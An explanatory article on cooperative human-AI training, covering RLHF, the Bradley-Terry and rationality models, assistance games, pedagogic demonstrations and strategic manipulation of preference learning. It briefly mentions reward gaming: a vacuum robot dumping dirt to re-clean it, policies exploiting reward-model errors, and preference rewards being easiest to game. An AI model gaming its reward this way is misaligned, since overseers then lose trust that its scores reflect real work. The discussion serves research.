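# Cooperative training between humans and AI systems, and what it requires of both

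## Learning from a person and learning with a person

Cooperative training covers methods in which a person and an AI system learn or decide together, so that the result depends on what each contributes. The person usually brings the goal, which is an idea of what would count as a good answer, a finished house or the right dinner. The AI system brings speed, skill or memory. Neither contribution is of much use until the two communicate, and researchers disagree about what they should communicate, how much the AI may assume about the person, and whether the person should have to change at all.

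Most of the work builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores and shifts towards the actions that score well. The best-known way to involve people is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn raw language models into usable assistants. In RLHF, people only judge the AI's outputs, whereas in a smaller line of research they act alongside the AI while it learns how to help.

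### Four terms, in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot is helping someone make a chickpea curry, but nobody has told it what the dish is. As far as the robot can tell, the chickpeas, onions and tomatoes on the counter could just as well be for a soup.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. The robot and the cook each have one. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions. For example, toasting cumin might earn 2 points if the dish is a curry but lose 3 points if it is a soup, because someone must then scrub the pan and start again. Peeling garlic earns 1 point either way. The dish is the hidden quantity that determines what the person wants, which researchers call the goal parameter and write as θ.

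Since the robot cannot observe θ, it works from a *belief*, meaning its probabilities over the possible values of θ. At first it gives curry and soup 50% each. Toasting cumin then has an expected score of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the robot peels garlic. Toasting cumin becomes the better choice only when the robot's probability for curry exceeds 80%.

A *best response* is the policy that does best given a fixed policy of the other party. If the cook takes out the ingredients for her own dish and ignores the robot, the robot's best response is roughly to peel garlic until it is more than 80% confident that she is making curry, and then to toast the cumin. This is only approximate because a full best response also accounts for the value of information. Asking "curry or soup?" may be more useful than either job, provided that the cook's policy includes answering. The best response changes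 with the cook's policy, so it can differ from one cook to another.

### RLHF in three steps

The usual reference point for RLHF is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors as annotators, people paid to judge or write training material.

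1. Annotators wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and annotators ranked them. From the rankings the team fitted a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer an annotator would prefer. This took about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning pushed the language model's policy towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The 31,000 or so prompts in this step carried no human labels at all, because the reward model now stood in for the annotators.

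Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The second step is part of the method's appeal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer. In the third step, a policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score will learn to exploit errors in that score, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as. Liu and colleagues also describe one-stage methods, notably direct preference optimization, which skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

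According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models, so RLHF is closer to an ongoing process than a single algorithm. Developers now also combine it with other kinds of training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe in which RLHF is the last of eight stages. Several earlier stages use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, while RLHF is used to improve open-ended quality, for which no such check exists. It raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team put this stage last because preference rewards are the easiest for a model to game.

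Amazon's team commissioned no new human annotation for any of the eight stages. Any human judgement in the recipe came from data and models that others had already released. Preference data are also still used to train frontier models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text used during reinforcement learning.

### How a choice becomes a score

Annotators supply choices and reinforcement learning needs numbers. To get from one to the other, developers assume something about how people choose. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that each answer has a hidden reward, and that the log odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between the two rewards:

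$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation, estimating the gap from the choices. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same 73% preference rate as rewards of 101 and 100, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note. A reward model can therefore learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good.

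People do not all choose with the same care, and the *rationality parameter*, written β, is there to express this. It multiplies the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.2 and the same gap of 1, the person picks the better option only about 55% of the time, and with β = 0 they choose at random. When β is large, they pick the better option almost every time.

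In the kitchen example, β determines how much each of the cook's choices changes the robot's belief about the dish. Suppose the cook reaches for coriander instead of parsley. Coriander is better by 1 for a curry, and parsley is better by 1 for a soup. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes β = 1 raises its belief in curry from 50% to 73%. A second ingredient that points the same way raises it to 88%, past the 80% threshold for toasting the cumin. A robot that assumes β = 0.2 moves only to 55% after the coriander and needs seven such hints in all to pass the threshold. One that assumes β = 5 is 99% sure after the coriander alone. If the cook was making soup and picked up the coriander by mistake, the two more cautious robots would lose a little time, but the third would ruin the soup. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally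 that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a system infers rewards from what people do.

β is easy to overlook in ordinary RLHF because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward gap. If every comparison has the same β, halving it and doubling all the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. β starts to matter when some choices deserve more trust than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that developers typically treat β as a constant, as though every annotator were equally reliable on every question and all errors were random noise.

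### The annotator leaves and the cook stays

The annotator in RLHF and the cook in the kitchen both supply information about what people want, but they have different relationships with the machine. The annotator is a source of data. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe the human labeller as an "oracle" that the learning system can query, and they cover only methods in which the learning does not wait for the person, who need not be there continuously. The annotator also need not be the person the AI will eventually serve. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

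An older idea would have treated all of humanity this way. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes a rough plan from before large language models became dominant. The plan was to gather a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function that people seem to follow, and then train an AI to maximise it. The people in the record would not have known that a machine was learning from them.

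The cook is a participant, since she can see the robot and what she does next depends on what it has just done. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contrast RLHF, which treats the human as an outside source of feedback, with their approach in *AssistanceZero*, which treats the human as another agent acting in the same environment. In their model, the person's policy depends on the current situation and on θ, and the assistant's policy depends on the history of what both have done. Since the assistant keeps changing the situation, it also keeps changing the person's behaviour, which it learns from.

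The cook may therefore act to inform the robot. She might set the cumin on the counter ten minutes before she needs it, just to show which dish she is making. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Brewing coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it, and a person who wanted it to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot's actions also change what the cook's actions mean. Once it has toasted the cumin, she has no reason to reach for the jar, but a program that treated her as a data source would count her not reaching for it as evidence that she is making soup.

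The two roles are less distinct in practice. When a developer repeats RLHF, annotators compare outputs from a newer model, so their judgements respond to the AI, but only from one training round to the next. Conversely, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the person as a participant in their theory, but they train the assistant by fixing a model of how the human acts and computing a best response to it, so software takes the person's place during training.

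An RLHF developer needs to know which answers people prefer. A developer who wants the AI to act with people must also model how they will react to actions the AI has not yet taken. Laidlaw and colleagues name the accuracy of this model as one of the two main obstacles to their approach. They also argue that training for highly rated single answers discourages clarifying questions, while an assistant whose score depends on the person's actual goal has a reason to ask what that goal is.

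### What every scheme must settle

Any scheme for training an AI with people has to specify what the person knows, what signal the AI receives, and which party adapts.

The simplest assumption is that the person has a settled goal and needs only to convey it. RLHF assumes somewhat less, that annotators can recognise the better of two answers even if they can't describe a good one. Even that can be too much to assume when people are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates such people, and in its simulations an assistant that ignored this could leave them worse off than having no assistant. Preferences can also change, and the formal model in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows them to do so from one round to the next.

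Comparisons are the most common signal, but Kaufmann and colleagues also list corrections, advice about actions, ratings, plain language and implicit feedback, which a person gives without meaning to. Researchers can interpret many of these with the same formula, in which β measures how reliably the person chose a given comparison, correction or demonstration from the alternatives. A richer signal carries more information per act, but researchers must assume more about why the person produced it.

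In RLHF, training seems to change only the AI, not the annotator. In the kitchen example, both may adapt, the robot to the dish and the cook to a helper that interprets her handling of every jar as a message. A designer can also teach people to judge better or to understand the system they are working with.

Four views of how to divide the work have grown up around these choices.

- The AI should infer a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley gave this view its standard form, the assistance game, in which person and AI share one reward function and only the person knows its goal parameter. Laidlaw and colleagues carry it on.
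- Human judgements are measurements, and developers should improve them or correct for their errors before training on them. Horter and colleagues work in this spirit when they lower β for each choice that a cognitive bias has probably shaped.
- The AI should protect and extend the person's control over what happens, without guessing at a goal. A team from UC Berkeley and Princeton takes this position in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), on the ground that intentions are hard to infer in complex settings.
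- Person and AI should both change. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, hold this view after reviewing more than 400 papers, and they criticise much earlier research for treating alignment as a static, one-way process.

The people behind these views overlap. Anca Dragan co-wrote both AssistanceZero and the 2016 paper on assistance games. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an online overview of safety research, also lists her as a co-author of a paper on training language-model agents to empower humans.

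## The view that the AI must find out a goal only the person knows

The assistance game was proposed to address an old problem: people often misstate what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which maximises its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up. A better reward function helps only until the next oversight, so they propose giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and leaving it to find out what that reward is while it works.

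An earlier method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to the best way of earning that reward. If a robot adopted that reward as its own, watching people get coffee in the morning would lead it to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot work for the person's reward. The assumption about behaviour is harder to fix, because a person who wants to teach the robot will stop acting in the most efficient way.

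### The game, item by item

The formal definition has eight items. In the kitchen they would look like this.

- *States*, S. A state covers everything both players can see, such as which pans are on the stove and how many onions someone has chopped.
- *Actions for the person*, Aᴴ. The cook can reach for a jar, stir, or wait.
- *Actions for the robot*, Aᴿ. These can differ from hers. The robot may chop faster but be unable to taste.
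- *Transitions*, T. This rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- *Goal parameters*, Θ. This is the set of dishes the cook might want. Only she observes which θ is the true one, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- *A shared reward function*, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). It scores each step for both players at once.
- *A common prior*, P₀. It gives the probability of each starting state and goal before anyone acts, and both players know it.
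- *A discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. It makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point earned two steps from now counts as 0.81.

Chance draws a starting state and a θ, and shows θ to the person alone. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both want the largest possible expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

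The robot's policy takes only states and actions as input. The reward measures how well the robot does, but the robot never sees it, since it could otherwise work out from the reward which dish the person wants.

This total includes no separate reward for teaching or learning, but both increase it. Part of the person's total comes from the robot's later actions, which depend on its belief about θ. She therefore gains by moving that belief towards the truth, and should be willing to give up some reward now to do it. The robot's total depends on θ, which it can't see, so any information about θ raises the total it can expect. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014) also had a helper that inferred a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. A person modelled this way doesn't take the helper into account, so she has no reason to teach it.

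Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot with an employee. An employer has to design pay and bonuses because employees have desires of their own. In the assistance game, the two players differ only in what they know, so once the robot knows θ they have nothing left to disagree about. This shared goal is the main attraction of the view, but it is also an assumption, because the definition stipulates a robot that cares about the person's reward without specifying how to train one. A later model, the off-switch game, applies the same reasoning to the question of when such a robot would let a person shut it down.

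### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows how much a person should give up to teach a robot what she wants. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

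Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot's decision depends only on μ, its average estimate of θ. The robot can expect a reward of 90μ from paperclips, 90(1 − μ) from staples, and 50 from making 50 of each. Making 50 of each is therefore best when μ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the person acts as though she were alone. She makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5, two staples when it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips.

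Now let θ be 0.52, so that she likes paperclips only slightly better. Two paperclips earn her 2 × 0.52 = 1.04, and the robot's 90 paperclips add 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1, which is 0.04 less. But the robot then takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, which adds 50 and brings the pair's total to 51.

The same comparison gives the cut-offs. Making two paperclips yields 2θ + 90θ = 92θ in total, and making one of each yields 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is better than two paperclips when 92θ < 51, so when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). By symmetry, it is better than two staples when 92(1 − θ) < 51, so when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). She should make one of each when θ is between those values.

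The robot might then learn that she follows this new rule. If she made one of each, it would now infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average of that range is still 0.5, so it would still make 50 of each. If she made two paperclips, its average estimate would be about 0.78 instead of 0.75, and it would still make 90 paperclips. Neither player would gain by changing policy again, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that in some games, when a robot expects an expert who acts as though alone, the person's best response to that robot is to act differently. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward.

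Averaged over all values of θ, though, teaching gains little in this game. The pair gets 92 × 0.75 = 69 if the person acts as though alone, and about 69.3 if she teaches. Teaching changes her behaviour only when θ falls in a band that covers 11% of cases, and the average gain within that band is 2.5. Even if the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be only 69.28, so communication can add little. She can also teach too much. If she made one of each whenever θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, the average would drop to 68.1, below the 69 the pair gets without teaching.

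### One planner in place of two players

In the paperclips game, one can find the best pair of policies by hand. Larger games can be much harder to solve. When both players have private information, each must reason about everything the other might have seen, and the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because it has only one piece of private information, and only one player knows it.

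Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace both players with one imaginary planner, which sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step, the planner tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that covers every goal she might have, such as "reach for coriander if you want curry, and for parsley if you want soup". She follows the part of the rule that matches her goal, and the planner updates its probabilities for θ based on what she did. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is θ, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible dishes becomes a problem with 2,000 states. For every pair of policies in the game, the planner has a policy that earns the same expected total reward, so the best planner policy also gives the best pair.

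In a POMDP, the belief summarizes everything about the past that matters for choosing the next move. If two different evenings leave the same pans on the stove and the same probabilities for curry and soup, the possible futures are the same, and so is the best next move. Because the planner has exactly the same information as the robot, there is a best pair of policies in which the robot remembers only the current state and its belief. The person sees everything the robot sees, so she can work out its belief too and use it to decide what still needs teaching.

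The remaining difficulty is the number of rules. A rule assigns one of the person's actions to each possible goal, so there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| of them, and a standard solver tries them all. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid this. Solvers usually plan backwards from the last step, and at each stage they evaluate a plan for the robot that already specifies how it would respond to each thing the person might do. Given that plan, a person who knows θ would choose the action that works out best for her. The solver can calculate that action for each goal separately and ignore every other rule. The result is still optimal, and the method reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

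Malik and colleagues timed both methods in a simulated kitchen with two ingredients, where each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing.

| Possible recipes | Rules for the person | Standard method | 2018 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 27 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 81 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 243 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 729 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

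The update also works if the person isn't perfectly rational. The solver can use probabilities over her actions instead of assuming she takes the best one, for example with the formula that contains the rationality parameter β. The robot still needs the formula that correctly describes her.

Six recipes make a small problem, and Lazarski and Fisac (2026) write in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that even with this exponential saving, planning over beliefs remains too slow for a robot that must decide as it works. They exactly solve a class of games in which one action by the person can reveal the goal, using four short calculations. They first work out how a person would act if she were alone, then what a robot would learn from her actions, then how a person who foresaw this would act, and finally how a robot should interpret that second person's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues gave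 up exactness and used reinforcement learning to train an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had used around ten or fewer.

### What teaching was worth in experiments

The 2016 paper tested teaching on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Some areas are worth more than others, and θ sets their values. The person steers the robot for the first half of each game, and it moves on its own for the second half. The robot learns by a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that she steers towards reward with some random error.

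Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of steering. The expert drives straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The instructive demonstrator chooses a path that will look to the robot like the behaviour θ would produce on average. In their illustration, that path visits both valuable areas. They tested both methods on 500 random values of θ and measured regret, which is how much more reward the robot would have earned had it known θ. With three features describing the grid, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3.

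In the ten-feature case, the squared error of the robot's estimate of θ fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, while regret fell by almost three quarters. The demonstrations conveyed what the robot needed to act well, which was much less than all of θ. They also worked best when the robot assumed moderate error in the person's steering, because many values of θ predict the same path if it assumes perfect steering, and all of them do if it assumes random steering.

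Both demonstrators were programs, and the one that taught knew exactly how the robot would learn. The experiment therefore measures how much good teaching helps a robot that doesn't expect to be taught. A robot that does expect it can gain more, as Malik and colleagues found in their kitchen task. The dish is either a sandwich, made of one meat and two bread, or a soup, made of one meat, one bread and two tomatoes, and the two players have two turns each. In the best pair of policies, the robot begins with meat, then the cook prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, so a cook who acted as though alone would never choose it. But preparing bread wouldn't show the robot which dish she wants, because both dishes use it. If she does nothing, a robot that knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup can infer that she wants a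 sandwich.

Researchers call an action *pedagogic* when a person chooses it partly to teach the robot. A robot's interpretation is *pragmatic* when it assumes the person chose the action to inform it. When the simulated cook acted pedagogically and the robot interpreted her actions pragmatically, they made the right dish every time. When the cook acted as though alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, they failed in up to half the games.

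Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people, which they call very preliminary. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one that read actions pragmatically and one that assumed the person acted alone. The difference in success across all tasks was marginal (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pragmatic one was clearly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. The experimenters had told people which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, so the pilot can't show that people teach unprompted. But many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest.

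### What each player has to do

The theorems assume that the person knows θ, but a robot may also be able to help someone who is still finding out what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a simulated assistant helped every kind of imperfect learner it was tested with, as long as it had the right model of how that person was learning.

Her goal must also stay fixed until the game ends. If the cook gives up on curry halfway through, the AI still treats the coriander she reached for earlier as evidence that she wants curry. For goals that change from round to round, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives bounds on how much the pair loses.

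The person must also consider what the robot will infer from her actions. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, teams with a cook who taught the robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over several ways of training the robot. Teams with a rational cook who didn't teach did so about 70% of the time.

The robot has to remain uncertain for as long as the evidence leaves room for doubt. Whether it does depends heavily on the prior, which a designer has to write down. By Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person does. If the designer left dal off the list of dishes and the cook is making dal, the robot will become more and more confident that the cook is making something else.

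The AI should ask about the goal when asking is worth the time, and designers don't have to program the questions in. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two simulated agents trained together on a shared reward, and only one of them, the principal, knew which objects to collect. The assistant learned to move into the principal's field of view beside an object, in effect asking whether to collect it, and the principal stepped closer to say yes. The principal's share of the reward averaged −0.1 and the assistant's 0.5. In a further experiment, people scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone. A robot can also ask by changing the person's options. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a helper that chooses which doors to unlock in a maze and learns where someone wants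 to go from the route she then takes.

Finally, the robot has to interpret the person's actions, and what an action means depends on what the person would have done with other goals. The cook's pause means "sandwich" only because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Lazarski and Fisac show that a robot that interprets people's actions as though they were acting alone can be limited in what it can infer, however rational the person is.

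All this assumes that the person and the robot have settled on the same code. If two signals are equally easy to send, "left jar means curry" works as well as "left jar means soup", but a cook who uses one with a robot that expects the other will get the wrong dinner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of policies is the best two players could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ, and they call it clearly infeasible to program a person to follow her half. They leave open how two independent players might arrive at compatible policies.

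### Several people, one assistant

When a robot works for one person, she can only hurt herself by misleading it. Once it works for several people who want different things, the game is no longer fully cooperative. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches a demonstration from each person and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards, though each person would rather it maximised her own.

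Suppose two cooks show the robot how much chilli they like. One uses 4 teaspoons, the other uses 2, and the robot settles on the average, 3. The first cook can get the 4 teaspoons she wants by using 6, since the average of 6 and 2 is 4. If the second cook expects this and uses none, the average is 3 again, but neither demonstration shows what the cook wants. Common methods of learning from pooled demonstrations can be manipulated in the same way, because they look for a reward function whose best policy matches the average features of what people did. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for these methods, a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation is unlikely to prevent manipulation in realistic cases.

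No clever rule removes the problem entirely. This follows from a theorem about collective decisions that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. If each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do, the rule must let a single person choose, allow only two outcomes, or be a lottery over rules of these two kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues look for a way around the theorem in the direct consequences of lying. The cook who puts in 6 teaspoons must eat that curry. If people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, honesty becomes their best policy. Even if they care less, they may have reason to lie less often. Suppose three people vote among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. If the other two vote for your second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 to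 you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, which is better for you whenever you value that option at more than 1/3. This is true for one third of all possible sets of values. When each vote also has direct consequences for the voter that matter as much as the outcome, the fraction falls to one ninth.

Their real-world case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. Within 24 hours pranksters had it producing racist remarks. They knew the bot was learning from them and had nothing to lose by feeding it extreme material. Fickinger and colleagues believe this would not have happened had Tay learned from people's work accounts. That is plausible, but using work accounts would also have changed who was talking and what they talked about.

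The robot may still learn too little from honest demonstrations. Suppose one person values curry, stew and soup at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Stew has the highest combined value, at 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would cook it when left to choose. In an earlier paper under the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that watches people repeatedly make their best choices and then commits to one option. The robot loses nothing after committing when there is only one person, but with several people its loss can keep growing in proportion to time.

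RLHF has the same weakness whenever annotators disagree and care about the result. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a single strategic labeller can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else shifts the whole policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that, with k labellers, any method that prevents this by making honesty always each labeller's best choice achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

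Their partial remedy is to estimate each labeller's reward function separately and combine the estimates by taking medians. If three cooks want 2, 3 and 4 teaspoons of chilli, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last cook claims to want 10, whereas the average would rise from 3 to 5. The method leaves labellers only a small incentive to misreport, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. This requires that each labeller's comparisons cover the range of possible outcomes well, and that the AI can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others.

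## The view that human judgements are measurements that can be improved

Even honest labellers can give a reward model misleading data, because their choices depend on the wording of the question, what the screen shows and how they understand the task. Survey designers face the same difficulty, and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) propose treating RLHF as a form of survey. On this view, a labeller's choice is a measurement of what the person wants, with errors like any other measurement. People can remain the judges of AI behaviour as long as developers find out where the errors come from and reduce or correct them.

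Developers can change what the algorithm assumes about how people choose to match how people actually choose, or they can change the question, the display or the instructions until people choose the way the algorithm assumes. Both approaches require someone to state the assumption exactly.

### Three ways to judge the same drive

When annotators compare two written answers, each answer has a single reward to enter into the Bradley-Terry formula. When they compare two stretches of behaviour, every step has its own reward, so the developer must decide which quantity to enter. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) study three candidates, which they call preference models, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. V\*(s) is the best total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the best it can expect once it has chosen action a there.

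- *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards within the clip, Σ rₜ. This is the usual assumption.
- *Regret* is what the agent's decisions cost it compared with the best it could have done, Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]. People should prefer the clip with less of it.
- *Change in expected return* is the reward within the clip plus the agent's best prospects at the end, minus its best prospects at the start: Σ rₜ + V\*(s_end) − V\*(s_start).

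One example is a vehicle on a grid. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the drive. Of the two paths compared, the one that collects more reward shows worse driving.

For example, suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. In the first clip it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a partial return of −2. It is now nine moves away and can still earn 41, so its best possible total falls to 39. In the second clip it makes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3, and its best possible total is still 44. Partial return ranks the first clip higher by 1. Regret is 5 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so it ranks the second higher, as does change in expected return.

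With β = 1, the partial return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the first clip, while the regret model predicts that more than 99% will choose the second. Suppose people judge by regret, but the developer fits a reward function assuming they judge by partial return. Both clips contain three moves, so the coin is the only difference the algorithm can use to explain the choices, and it will assign a coin a reward of about −5.

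Regret and change in expected return always agree when an action's result is certain, but they can differ when the result depends on chance. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in a hundred. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the regret is 1 whether the ticket wins or not. The change in expected return is +98 for a winning ticket and −2 for a losing one. A person who judges by change in expected return therefore gives credit for luck as well as for the decision, unlike a person who judges by regret.

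Without training, people's choices seem closer to regret than to partial return. In all four experiments where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the two, regret better predicted the untrained group's choices. Fitting the algorithm to the person would therefore mean assuming regret, but regret takes more computation. Every time the algorithm revises its estimate of the reward function, it must also re-estimate what the best behaviour would be, whereas partial return only requires addition.

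Regret may not be quite right either. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that regret is calculated as if the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends. If a short route finishes near a cliff and the trained agent is likely to drive off it, a labeller would do better to prefer the longer route.

The issue does not affect most language-model training for now, because annotators judge one answer at a time, which largely removes the differences between the models of human preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models trained on longer sequences of decisions.

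### Helping the person fit the algorithm

The experiments used a delivery game on a grid. Subjects first learned the value of everything in the game, including a destination worth 50 and a sheep worth −50. They then compared pairs of short clips, most three moves long. The researchers tried three interventions.

The first displayed the hidden quantity beside each clip. One group saw the partial return and another saw the regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told either group to use the numbers. This was a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward function that RLHF is meant to find.

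The second experiment trained people to follow one preference model. They learned to calculate the quantity that model is based on and practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12 of them. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return, and the last group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

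The last two columns below give the share of choices that the target model predicts when it allows for no random error.

| Intervention | Target model | Subjects (intervention / control) | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
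| Train | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reword, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

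Showing people the quantity and training them produced statistically significant shifts towards both models, while rewording the question did so only for partial return. Wording is easy to change, but its effects are evidently hard to predict. In the game with chance, where tunnels sent the vehicle to a random exit, neither question significantly shifted people's choices towards the model it was meant for. The question written for change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead made their choices significantly more likely under the regret model.

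The training result is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the trained group was also asked a different question. People who had learned partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the wording. It is also debatable whether someone who answers the first question is expressing a preference or just adding up a score.

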